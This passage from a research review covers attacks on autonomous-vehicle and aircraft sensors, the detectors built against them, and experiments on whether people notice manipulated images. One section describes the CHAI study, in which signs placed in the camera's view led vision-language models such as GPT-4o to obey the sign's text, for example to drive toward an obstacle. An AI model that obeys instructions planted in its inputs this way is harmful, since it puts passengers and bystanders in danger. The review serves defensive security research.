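The parts of a car exchange readings and commands over a shared network called the CAN bus. A typical message, or frame, carries up to eight bytes of data and no proof of who sent it. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested five detectors that judge each frame only by its own data bytes, so their results show what happens without a consistency check.

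The data came from a real car on a test stand, and about 3.2% of the 1.55 million frames were malicious. In testing, a neural network falsely flagged 0.09% of unaltered frames and missed 25% of malicious ones. Extra trees, a model that combines many randomized decision trees, falsely flagged 0.21% and missed 11%. On a bus that carries 1,000 frames a second, even the neural network would raise nearly one false alarm a second.

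Hossain and Moriano then changed each byte by at most 1 or 5 units out of 255. They computed the changes against a neural network and reused them on the tree models. The table gives the miss rates before and after the strongest of these attacks, with changes of up to 5 units.

| Content of the malicious frames | Extra trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random data | 0% → 0% | 2% → 4% |
| False maximum speed | 3% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
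| Reverse light on | 2% → 50% | 11% → 46% |
| Reverse light off | 43% → 99.7% | 63% → 86% |
| False maximum coolant temperature | 31% → 67% | 100% → 100% |

The two figures in each cell come from different sets of frames, which is why one rate falls. Hossain and Moriano conclude that the neural network can fail completely under attack, while extra trees generally stays below a miss rate of 60%. The coolant result is weak evidence for this, because the neural network missed all 88 unaltered frames as well as all 6 altered ones. Extra trees also did worse than the neural network on both kinds of altered reverse-light frames.

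Altering harmless frames rarely caused false alarms, doing so in at most 0.5% of cases for extra trees and 1.8% for the neural network. Missed attacks were the bigger problem, though Hossain and Moriano do not claim that an altered malicious frame would still have its intended effect on the car.

A consistency check could help with the reverse-light frames. A message that the light is off is normal in most driving, which may be why both models missed so many of these frames even before any alteration. The message is suspicious only when the gearbox is in reverse, and a detector that processes one frame at a time can't compare the two.

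### Cameras and lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker can fire a laser at the sensor so that false pulses arrive when real reflections would, which adds points where there is no object. If the points look enough like a car, the victim's car may brake.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adding a camera protects against lidar spoofing. The attacker could insert up to 200 lidar points but could not tamper with the camera and knew nothing about the perception software. When the attacker placed a fake car without regard to the camera image, three of four models that combine camera and lidar accepted it less than 5% of the time. The models had no special defence against spoofing, but they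 generally ignored the fake points because they found no matching car in the image.

The fourth model, EPNET, remained vulnerable, which Hallyburton and colleagues attribute to its high rate of false detections. Even without an attack, nearly 40% of the objects it reported in the test data were not there.

The results were different when the attacker placed the false points in line with a real car. A single camera measures an object's direction well but gives little direct information about its distance. If a real car is 25 metres away, false lidar points at 32 metres in the same direction still match a car in the image. In one example, 20 false points placed 7 metres behind a real car made the software report the car at the false position, although the lidar had also recorded 238 genuine points from the real car.

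Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven models, using recorded street scenes. For nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points created a false object. At 35 metres, some combination also made about half of the real cars disappear from the output of every model except EPNET.

These figures describe the attacker's best option for each car, not the success rate of a single attempt. An attacker on the road would not know in advance which combination works. However, the points did not need to be carefully arranged, and the smallest number that worked was usually below 20.

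The researchers also showed with real hardware that a laser could place false points at chosen distances behind a car. The spoofing device and the victim stayed still, and the researchers had not fully demonstrated the attack with both the device and the target car moving. The perception models all date from 2021 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current cars, but the geometry still applies to any check that takes only direction from the camera.

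Some detectors look for physical contradictions within the lidar data. CARLO rejects an object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it, and ShadowCatcher looks for the empty region that a solid object should leave behind it. CARLO works well against fake cars just ahead of the victim, but at 30 metres it barely reduced the success of even the simpler attack, because fewer pulses reach an object at that distance. Duke University's project summary, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that the attack in line with a real car evaded CARLO, ShadowCatcher and a third detector called SVF.

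### Following objects over time

A moving camera can supply the distance that one image lacks. As a car drives forward, nearby objects shift more in the image than distant ones, and software can calculate distances from these shifts. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, use this to check other sensors. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It finds distinctive points in each image, such as the corners of objects.
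2. It matches the points across successive images and calculates their positions in three dimensions.
3. It predicts where those points should appear in the next image if the reported position, distance or label is true.
4. It compares the prediction with the real image. A large error usually indicates a contradiction.

If the reported GNSS position drifts to the left, the predicted points shift too, but the real ones don't. If a spoofed lidar reports an obstacle at the wrong distance, its predicted points don't fit the image either. Sometimes a small error is the warning sign. If an obstacle vanishes from the car's list of objects but its points still appear where PhyScout predicted, the obstacle is probably still there.

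Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout with the open-source driving software Apollo in a simulator, and also on a physical vehicle. In the simulator they altered the software's internal values directly. One attack added 0.2 metres to the car's sideways position for ten frames, and another changed an object's label to "bird" for fifty frames. They report that PhyScout detected every attack within 100 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

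This result depends on genuine camera images, because PhyScout checks everything else against them. Some of its checks also need the attack to begin after the car has seen the object correctly. The check for hidden obstacles starts from an object that the software detected a moment earlier, and the check for wrong labels looks for a change of label. A sticker that makes the software misread a stop sign from the first frame would cause no such change. Xu and colleagues expect attacks on perception to flicker because they work only at certain distances and angles. Flicker would give these checks a change to detect, but a steadier attack might not.

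PercepGuard, the detector in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, compares an object's label with its motion. If the software labels a car as a pedestrian, the "pedestrian" may cross the image much faster than a person could. PercepGuard also accounts for the speed of the car carrying the camera. It caught 99% of adaptive attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

This is one of the strongest results for any detector of manipulated images, because the attackers knew about the defence. To evade it, they had to fool the classifier and also make the false label match the object's movement. The false-alarm rate is still high for use on the road. If it applies to each tracked object, a street with 20 road users would produce one false alarm on average. The method also can't distinguish between objects that move the same way, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs, which both stand still.

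### Satellite navigation

A GNSS receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. It needs four satellites because it has to find three coordinates and the error of its own clock. With a fifth, it can check whether all the signals are consistent with one position. This check works well against a faulty satellite or a single false signal, but it fails when an attacker imitates all the satellites and makes their signals consistent with the same false position.

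Some receivers have several antennas and can measure the direction each signal comes from. Genuine satellite signals arrive from across the sky, while signals from one spoofing transmitter all arrive from the same direction. An attacker would have to transmit from several places at once to evade this check.

A detector can also compare the GNSS position with measurements from an inertial sensor, which records acceleration and rotation without a radio signal. A computer adds up these measurements to track position. A sudden false jump of 100 metres in the GNSS position stands out at once, since no vehicle accelerates that fast.

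Slow drift is much harder to detect because the inertial position also drifts. If the accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the position error after time *t* is ½*bt*². With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, that is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A false GNSS position that moves away at a steady speed *v* is *vt* from the truth. The defender can be sure of an attack only when this exceeds what the inertial error could explain, and the largest possible excess is

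*v*²/(2*b*)

| Speed of the false drift | Largest excess, *b* = 0.01 m/s² | Largest excess, *b* = 0.0001 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m per minute | 139 m | 13.9 km |
| 10 m per minute | 1.4 m | 139 m |
| 1 m per minute | 1.4 cm | 1.4 m |

Ordinary GNSS errors can be several metres, so an excess of 1.4 metres would go unnoticed. Using an inertial sensor that is 100 times better lets the defender detect drifts only ten times slower than before. These are calculations for an idealized sensor with one kind of error, not measured detection rates, but they show why a check that reliably catches sudden jumps may miss an attacker who introduces the error gradually.

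In practice the comparison can be even weaker, because navigation systems commonly use GNSS to estimate and correct the inertial sensor's errors. A slow false drift can therefore enter those corrections and make the inertial data agree with the false GNSS data. The same process moved the estimated position of the parked vehicle in the theoretical example.

Detectors can also check sensor data against cameras and maps. PhyScout's comparison with the camera image doesn't rely on inertial measurements, which helps when the inertial sensor is poor. A map check can miss an attack. Xu and colleagues cite one in which the false GNSS route follows the shape of real roads, so the reported path looks plausible on the map while the vehicle drives somewhere else.

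### What the attacker must be unable to change

The successful checks all relied on information that the attacker couldn't alter. The reconstruction detector used readings from other parts of the plant. Camera-lidar fusion used the image, and its protection largely disappeared once the attacker exploited the one quantity that the image didn't determine. PercepGuard relies on an object's track through the image, and an inertial check relies on corrections that don't come from the false GNSS signal. A second sensor may add very little protection if it shares a network, a controller or a calibration source with the first.

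Extra sensors make it harder for an attacker to reach them all, but they also create more opportunities for false alarms. Five sensors that measure the same quantity form ten pairs. If each comparison has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the combined rate can be as high as about 1%. If the noise follows a bell curve, the designer can bring the combined rate back to 0.1% by raising each threshold from 3.29 to 3.89 standard deviations. Each pair can then disagree by 18% more before triggering an alarm than if there were only two sensors. This gives an attacker more leeway, but the benefit of three additional sensors usually outweighs it.

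Sensors that no one has tampered with also disagree for reasons other than random noise. Lidar pulses can pass through a glass wall that is clearly visible to a camera, and a camera may detect nothing in darkness while lidar still works. Raising the threshold slightly won't prevent the resulting false alarms, because the disagreement is large and lasts as long as the conditions do. Plant sensors also change with age. Erba and Tippenhauer note that drift can make a detector's model of normal operation outdated and so cause false alarms. One of the detectors they examined had originally performed poorly on a second SWaT sensor because the process itself had drifted.

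When two sensors disagree, the system has to choose which one to rely on, and an attacker can exploit that choice. CARLO rejects objects that laser pulses seem to pass through. Hallyburton and colleagues found that an attacker could add false points behind a real car, so that the car seemed transparent and CARLO removed it from the list of obstacles. With up to 200 false points, the attack could succeed more than 40% of the time for cars 50 metres away.

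## Perception experiments: what people see in a manipulated image

When automated checks raise no alarm, the last safeguard is often a person looking at the scene. It matters whether that person can see the change, whether it sways their judgement and whether they recognize it as tampering. The answers can differ for the same image. If someone casts a shadow on a stop sign so that a car's software misses the sign, a driver may see the shadow clearly, read the sign correctly and never suspect an attack.

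The person must also be looking at the manipulated image. A driver sees the road through the windscreen, so the driver never sees a change to the camera's data. A radiologist or drone operator sees the altered picture on a screen, and a sticker on a sign is visible to everyone who passes.

### How far small changes sway people

Some perturbations are too small for anyone to see. In a well-known example, a network labels a panda as a gibbon after a change of less than one level on the 0–255 brightness scale. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store a change that small.

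In their own experiment, Elsayed and colleagues used changes of 32 levels, which people could notice on the screen. They computed the perturbations to make ten neural networks choose the wrong label, after blurring the images roughly as the human eye does. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it was just as large but no longer lined up with the picture. This flipped version hardly affected the networks. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random black-and-white patterns, and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

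For each of the three pairs of labels, most participants were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently from a new analysis of the same data.

Extra errors alone could mean that the perturbation hid part of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both labels were wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane, perturbed by 40 levels towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of images, they chose the attacker's label significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance, so the perturbation did push them towards that label.

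Drivers usually have more than 71 milliseconds to look at a sign. When Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 other people look at the cat and dog images for as long as they liked, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The researchers acknowledge that some of this effect may come from hidden detail.

They then ran three experiments with smaller changes (2, 4, 8 and 16 levels) and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, so chance is 50%. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, averaged over the four sizes.

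| The two versions | Participants | Chose the version the networks favoured |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to be more or less cat-like to the networks | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

In the last experiment, the question alternated between "more cat-like" and "more truck-like", and the answers changed with it. This rules out the explanation that people simply preferred the sharper picture.

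The effect is real but very small. With changes of 2 levels, participants in the last experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time. One person would have to answer about 2,400 such questions before a score of 52% could be distinguished from guessing. A neural network that was not used to compute the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. People made relatively few errors when they labelled the altered pictures one at a time, even with changes of 16 levels.

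Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported a much larger effect, but on a different task. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some images, and asked them to guess those answers. In the first of eight experiments, 185 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. Participants chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

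A participant can choose the network's label over a random one without seeing the object. If the pattern is an orange-yellow blob and the labels are "bagel" and "pinwheel", the colour is enough to pick "bagel". Zhou and Firestone checked for this by replacing the random label with the network's second choice, such as "pretzel". The share of images on which people tended to agree with the network fell from 94% to 71%.

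In a harder version, participants chose from 48 labels, and 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. Chance was only about 2%, so two matches in 48 images would beat it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) disputes the general conclusion because it found that agreement varied widely between people and images, and fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and labels.

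### Why influence is not detection

None of these participants had to say whether someone had altered an image. In the cat-or-truck experiment, both versions carried a perturbation, so participants had no clean picture for comparison. The forced choice also excluded the answer most people would probably give, that an omelette looks like neither a cat nor a truck. A participant who made the predicted choice slightly more than half the time may not have noticed anything unusual.

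When a perturbation sways people, they may be less likely to detect it, because someone who is confident of what they saw has little reason to look for tampering. In the aeroplane trials, participants answered fastest for the group of images in which the perturbation swayed them most. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that they answered faster because they were more confident.

Zhou and Firestone's participants knew from the start that something was odd about the images, so their guesses do not show that they would have noticed it unprompted. Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like an object and appearing to be one, since people can see a dog's shape in a cloud without taking the cloud for a dog.

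A test of detection would have to score both misses and false alarms. Veerabadran and colleagues came closest to such a test with a control experiment on distortion, in which the perturbations that matched the picture looked more distorting than their mirror images. This shows that people can see something of the perturbation when they closely compare two versions of an image, which a driver looking at the road cannot do.

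Because the manipulation influences people only weakly, they can also notice the machine's mistakes. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that doctors may easily catch attacks that use invisible noise, because the machine's wrong diagnosis contradicts what they can see in the scan. Likewise, a driver who still reads "stop" can notice that the car isn't slowing down, even without seeing anything wrong with the sign.

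### Altered stop signs in virtual reality

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avara*, tested drivers wearing a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. The introduction reports 60 participants, but the methods section describes 89. The paper also reports seven versions of the altered sign but plots results for eight.

Each participant rode in a simulated self-driving car at 30 miles an hour and could take over at any time. The car stopped at a normal stop sign and then at a dirty one, but drove past a third that had been altered. Participants had been told only that the study was about how easy the car was to use.

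In a pilot study, many people started braking when they saw a red shape in the distance, then paid the sign little attention as they got closer. Ma and colleagues therefore brightened the scene for the final experiment and cut the speed from 45 to 30 miles an hour, which made the signs easier to see.

The experiment measured how long participants looked at the sign, how abnormal they later rated it on a scale of 1 to 5, and how many took control of the car before reaching it. All three were higher for the altered sign than for the dirty one, with average ratings of 3.60 and 2.28. But the car also behaved differently, so people may have looked longer at the altered sign, and remembered it as stranger, because the car was about to drive past it.

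Comparing the altered signs with one another avoids this problem, because the car did not respond to any of them. Participants looked longest at the signs altered by two attacks, SLAP and FTE, and rated them the most abnormal. They spent less time looking at a sign with stickers (RP2), the strongest of three shadows, and the weaker of two digital perturbations (FGSM).

The pattern for taking over was almost the reverse:

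| Attack | Participants who took over |
|---|---|
| Shadow | 81% |
| FGSM | 70% |
| FTE | 58% |
| SLAP | 52% |

The FGSM perturbations had a size of 0.0175 or 0.02. If that is on the usual scale from 0 to 1, they changed the image by only 4 or 5 levels out of 255. The 70% of drivers who took over were much more likely reacting to a car that was not braking than to so small a change. One participant took over at every crossing out of general distrust.

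The differences between attacks are also uncertain. If Ma and colleagues divided the participants evenly, only about 11 people saw each version per drive. And the rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's total of 37 participants (42%) who took over at the altered sign on their first drive.

Of the 91 people who completed the first drive, 34 either noticed no odd behaviour or named the wrong crossing, although the car had driven past a stop sign. Ma and colleagues then explained adversarial attacks, showed examples, and repeated the drive. This time, 75 of 89 people named the right crossing, and 57 took over. The altered sign was third again, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

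The interviews give some evidence on whether people recognize tampering. Two drivers saw the change but found an innocent explanation for it. One saw "a big black hole" on the sign and guessed that the sign was broken. The other noticed a shadow and thought it was normal.

### Calculated distances and what drivers noticed

Researchers often use pixel values to estimate how visible a perturbation is, without testing it on people. Ma and colleagues compared four such measures with their drivers' responses. *L*₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes, and *L*₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Average structural similarity (ASS) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) is designed to account for how visible each change is.

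These measures can disagree. Changing 10,000 pixels by 1 level each gives an *L*₁ of 10,000, as does changing 100 pixels by 100 levels each, but *L*₂ is 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The first change might be a faint haze over the whole sign and the second a small dark spot, and no formula can determine which one a driver would notice.

The table gives the correlations that Ma and colleagues found, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

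| Measure | Length of gaze | Taking over | Rated abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L*₁ | −0.11 | 0.43 | −0.25 |
| *L*₂ | 0.36 | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| ASS | 0.14 | 0.13 | −0.54 |
| PSD | 0.29 | −0.02 | −0.36 |

*L*₁ and ASS did not predict how long people looked at the sign, and *L*₂, ASS and PSD did not predict whether people took over. Signs with larger changes by *L*₁, *L*₂ and PSD tended to be rated *more* normal, the opposite of what would be expected. The ASS figure of −0.54 is in the expected direction if a high score means that two images are similar, but Ma and colleagues describe ASS as a measure of dissimilarity, which would put it in the wrong direction too.

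The paper reports a correlation between PSD and drivers' awareness, which seems to conflict with its conclusion that the common measures do not reflect what drivers perceive. The PSD claim is based on the correlation of 0.29 for gaze, which is weak. PSD was 1.0 for the SLAP sign and 0.12 to 0.22 for the shadows, stickers and digital perturbations, so it separated SLAP from the rest but hardly distinguished among the rest. Ma and colleagues prefer *L*₂ because its correlations are relatively strong, although one of the strongest has the wrong sign.

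Even the stronger correlations may be due to chance. The paper does not make clear whether the data points are participants or versions of the sign. If they are versions of the sign, there are only eight, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant. None does. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a small calculated distance means drivers won't notice a change, but it doesn't show which measure would work better.

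### Radiologists looking for fake scans

Zhou and colleagues asked people to tell altered mammograms from real ones. They trained a neural network to insert signs of cancer into healthy mammograms and remove them from cancerous ones. The fakes reversed a diagnostic program's output in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly.

Five breast-imaging specialists then judged 436 mammograms, half of them fake, as "real", "not real" or "unsure". Next, they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its fake counterpart and the difference between the two. Finally, they judged 440 new images, again half fake. In the table, "real images doubted" includes the few that a reader was unsure about. The *d*′ values are calculated from the published rates.

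| Reader's experience | Fakes caught: before → after training | Real images doubted: before → after | *d*′: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 6% → 15% | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 35% → 51% | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 0% → 3% | above 2 → 1.9 |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 6% → 5% | 2.1 → 2.2 |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 39% → 35% | 0.1 → −0.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training showed promise, since two readers caught significantly more fakes. But no reader clearly improved in *d*′, which measures how well they tell fake images from real ones. The reader with 13 years' experience also doubted many more real images, and so had become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. The reader with 12 years' experience caught 16 percentage points more fakes with only a few more false alarms, which could be a worthwhile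 tradeoff.

The least experienced reader did no better than guessing, but experience doesn't explain the rest of the differences. The best reader had half as many years in the field as the most experienced one, who caught only 29% of the fakes before training.

The first test asked the readers whether images were real, so they knew from the start that some might be fake. The study therefore measures the effect of training, not of a warning. It doesn't show how many fakes the readers would have noticed during ordinary diagnosis, when nobody had raised the possibility.

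In an earlier session, the five readers judged 100 images without knowing that all were real. Three readers each doubted at least 40% of the images. Once fakes were included, the reader with 7 years' experience doubted only 6% of the real images. Seeing fakes may have taught this reader what to look for, but in practice a doctor or driver may never have seen one.

If one scan in 1,000 were fake, only about 1% of even this reader's alarms would be genuine.

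These rates do not carry over to driving. The radiologists only had to look for fakes, and they averaged 7 to 19 seconds per image in the first mixed test. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 94 metres in 7 seconds, several times the distance it needs to stop. The driver also has to watch the rest of the road, and Elsayed and colleagues note that the eye resolves much less detail away from the centre of vision. A doctor who doubts a scan can compare it with older ones or read the patient's notes, but a driver has to decide before reaching the crossing, and braking hard for no reason can cause a collision.

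The driver's task is easier than the radiologist's in one respect. A fake tumour replaces the evidence the radiologist needs, but the driver can usually still read a stop sign with stickers on it. The driver only has to judge whether the car should be slowing down, not whether the sign is authentic.

### Signs that anyone can read

An attack can also use visible words. Some experimental vehicles and drones use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, showed that such a model may treat a written sign in the camera's view as an instruction. As with a sticker on a stop sign, the attacker needs no access to the vehicle's software or sensors.

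They tested GPT-4o and an open model, InternVL, on recorded or simulated scenes and on a small robot car. The results below for recorded and simulated scenes are from images not used to design the signs. Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o: no sign → sign | InternVL: no sign → sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
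| Finding a particular vehicle from the air | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
| Driving decisions | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle in front | 4% → 88% | 17% → 54% |
| Robot car, sign at the side | 4% → 93% | 17% → 42% |

Without a sign, InternVL already directed the robot car into the obstacle 17% of the time, so the sign at the side raised the rate by 25 percentage points, to 42%. Both models are now well behind the newest ones, and Burbano and colleagues used them without special training for driving, so the rates may not apply to a current vehicle.

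In one test with the robot car, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, but gave the sign as the reason it was safe to proceed. A person would probably read the sign and ignore it, since a piece of paper on another vehicle has no authority over traffic.

Such a sign, like the road patch that resembles dirt, changes the image greatly by the pixel measures. In one example, a sign misled the model only after Burbano and colleagues changed its colours but kept the wording. A passer-by could see both versions clearly but could not tell which one was dangerous.

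Bystanders can read the sign and report it, which Burbano and colleagues consider a drawback for the attacker. They found that signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, and the message on these could be less obvious in an English-speaking area. An attacker could also show the message on a display and clear it afterwards. But they report no test of whether bystanders would become suspicious. Streets are full of advertisements, notices and temporary signs, and a passer-by could recognize one as an attack only if they knew that a vehicle might obey it.

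## Studies of drivers and pilots who receive no warning

A passer-by can ignore a strange sign, but a driver or pilot has to deal with what the vehicle does next. If no alarm sounds, stopping an attack takes four steps:

1. Look at a display, or a part of the scene, where the manipulation shows.
2. Notice that something is wrong.
3. Realize that someone may be causing it.
4. Act before it does harm.

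Participants in experiments have failed at different steps. Very few completed the third, although some acted correctly without it.

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, explain the third step with a model of how people detect deception on the internet. In this model, a person who sees a reading that contradicts their expectations thinks of possible explanations, tests each one, and combines those they haven't ruled out into a judgement. A pilot whose airspeed display drops to zero might think of a blocked sensor, a broken display or a failed engine. If the pilot doesn't also think of an attack, testing the other explanations won't identify it.

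### Drivers shown a car under attack

Zhang, Chen and Xiong surveyed 100 car owners in the United States for *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (2023). The survey covered an altered stop sign and the road patch that looks like dirt, and each person saw a clean picture and an altered picture of each scene. They rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the picture showed a stop sign or clear lane lines, that a car's AI would detect these, and that a person or the AI would drive there safely. Nobody told them that some pictures showed attacks.

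Participants rated the altered pictures clearly lower than the clean ones, so they could see a difference. The ratings don't show whether they recognized tampering, because this part of the survey did not ask whether anyone had altered the scene. Someone may rate lane lines as less clear because there is dirt on the road.

They also expected the AI to have more trouble than a person with the altered stop sign. They expected no such gap in detecting the lanes on the dirty road, although the patch was designed to defeat a lane-centring system. On average, they rated the AI above the midpoint of the scale even for altered pictures.

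Each participant then imagined supervising a self-driving car and watched an 11-second simulation of one of the attacks. In the dirty-road video, seen by 43 people, the car swerves left and hits an oncoming truck. Twenty-eight people blamed an error or confusion in the AI. Twenty-four mentioned the condition of the road, and several of them noticed the patch but took it for ice or water, hazards they knew from their own driving.

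In the stop-sign video, the car overshoots the sign without an accident. Of the 57 people who saw it, 54 wrote that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign. Only 13 wrote that the AI had not stopped or that a person had intervened (one answer could count in both categories). Three mentioned something wrong with the sign, and one suggested vandalism. Most of this group therefore failed at the second step. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sign's size and angle in the video may have hidden the alteration, and that human drivers often overshoot stop signs too.

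On average, neither group believed that an intentional attack had caused what they saw. The survey included no video of an ordinary malfunction, so we can't tell whether the attacks made people more suspicious than a fault would have. Watching a short clip is also easier than supervising a car for an hour, but a clip doesn't show the viewer how the car normally behaves. Participants in the virtual-reality study *Avara* saw the car stop normally first, and many still missed or misplaced its mistake.

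A driver's expectations affect whether they watch for problems. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (2022), showed students a normal stop sign and one covered with a transparent, multicoloured pattern. The table gives the average agreement, on a scale of 1 to 5, of the 205 participants who passed both attention checks.

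| Statement | Normal sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| "I think this image shows a stop sign" | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Current AI will classify it as a stop sign | 4.50 | 4.15 |

The students realized that the pattern would be harder for the AI than for them, but they expected only a small drop in its performance. In the original tests of that attack, the classifier recognized none of the altered signs. Garcia and colleagues conclude that people greatly overestimate AI in this situation.

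The comparison is imperfect because the attack was computed against a particular classifier from 2017. The 0% result doesn't apply to every car on the road, so a participant who expected a newer car to read the sign may have been right. The study gives better evidence about where the belief comes from. Students who trusted automated driving more gave the AI higher ratings on the altered sign (a correlation of 0.27), but those who said they understood AI better were no more accurate about it. People can apparently have a general idea of how AI works without knowing that a coloured pattern can hide a stop sign from it. A driver who is sure the car has read the sign has no reason to move a foot to the brake until the car fails to slow down.

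### Student pilots with false GPS data

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Seven were beginners without a licence, 14 had a private licence, and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor's rating. They flew a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft, through three scenarios:

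- On a flight from Naples to Fort Myers, false distances, times and headings led the pilot towards a different airport.
- On an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, the display showed too high a speed and a heading that led to the parallel runway.
- After take-off from Daytona Beach, the displayed airspeed fell to 60 knots and then to zero.

No alarm sounded, and there was no air traffic controller to notice a deviation. The average response times were:

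| Experience | Pilots | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 7 | 52 seconds |
| Private licence | 14 | 47 seconds |
| Commercial licence or instructor | 9 | 42 seconds |

At 100 knots, an aircraft travels about 2.4 kilometres in 47 seconds. That distance may be acceptable in the middle of a flight, but it is a long way on an approach to one of two parallel runways.

The order of the averages is plausible, but the reported significance is weak evidence that experience caused the difference. Durieux and colleagues report a test statistic of 221.90 against a critical value of 7.71. That critical value fits a comparison of two groups with six measurements in total, but for 30 pilots in three groups it should be 3.35. A statistic of 221.90 would mean that pilots within each group typically differed by only about one second, which is hard to believe of people reacting to a confusing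 situation.

The pilots spent 71% of their viewing time on the main flight data, much of which was false. In the first scenario, the simulator could not falsify the moving map on the second screen, which still showed the aircraft's true position, so pilots could have found the discrepancy by comparing the two screens. A real attack would normally shift the map as well, so a pilot in the air would have had fewer clues. The researchers measured viewing time by eye with a stopwatch. Pilots who watched the main display more tended to respond later, but this link accounted for only about 4% of the variation in response times.

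All the participants, whatever their experience, seemed at first to suspect a failure of the radio or navigation instruments, even though a questionnaire before the flight had asked about their trust in GPS and their understanding of its risks. The more experienced pilots were more likely to use the radio when unsure, and were misled or put in danger less often.

In two of the scenarios, an instrument failure was a particularly sensible guess. An aircraft normally measures airspeed from air pressure, not GPS, so false satellite signals would not usually make the airspeed display drop to zero. A pilot who blamed the airspeed instrument was reasoning correctly about a real Cessna. The first scenario, which used false distances and headings, is a fairer test of whether pilots think of spoofing.

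The paper also reports that pilots at every experience level looked for information that confirmed their first idea, while overconfidence and fixation on the GPS were more common among the less experienced. One analyst coded these biases as present or absent, using unvalidated indicators. Durieux and colleagues treat the results as exploratory descriptions that do not establish any bias.

### Pilots who looked at the right instrument

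A pilot can look at the right display and still draw the wrong conclusion. Gontar and colleagues tested this with licensed pilots in a simulated approach to Munich. The pilots were flying towards a radio beacon and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before it. In the attacked group, the needle that points to the beacon suddenly swung 180 degrees when the beacon was still 8 miles ahead. The needle normally does this only when the aircraft passes over the beacon.

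Without a warning, six of the ten attacked pilots turned too early, compared with none of the 11 in the unattacked group. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in 1,000. The attacked group averaged about 6,100 hours of flying experience against 950 for the unattacked group, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

An eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked in the 25 seconds after the attack began. The attacked pilots spent 47% of their viewing time on the navigation displays, compared with 27% in the other group, and 35% on speed, height and attitude, compared with 60%. They had noticed something and were looking in the right area. But according to Gontar and colleagues, more than half of them blamed their own flying rather than the beacon. They thought they had flown past it, so they turned at once.

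The cover story makes this result more convincing, because the pilots believed the study was about cockpit design. However, each pilot flew the approach once with a warning of a possible cyber-attack and once without, and some got the warned flight first. Those pilots already had some reason to suspect an attack on their second flight, so six out of ten may understate the problem. Gontar and colleagues also report that the pilots didn't consider an attack while troubleshooting. They infer this largely from a questionnaire about what help the pilots would have liked, which is weaker evidence than asking them during the flight what had made the needle swing.

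### Pilots who recovered

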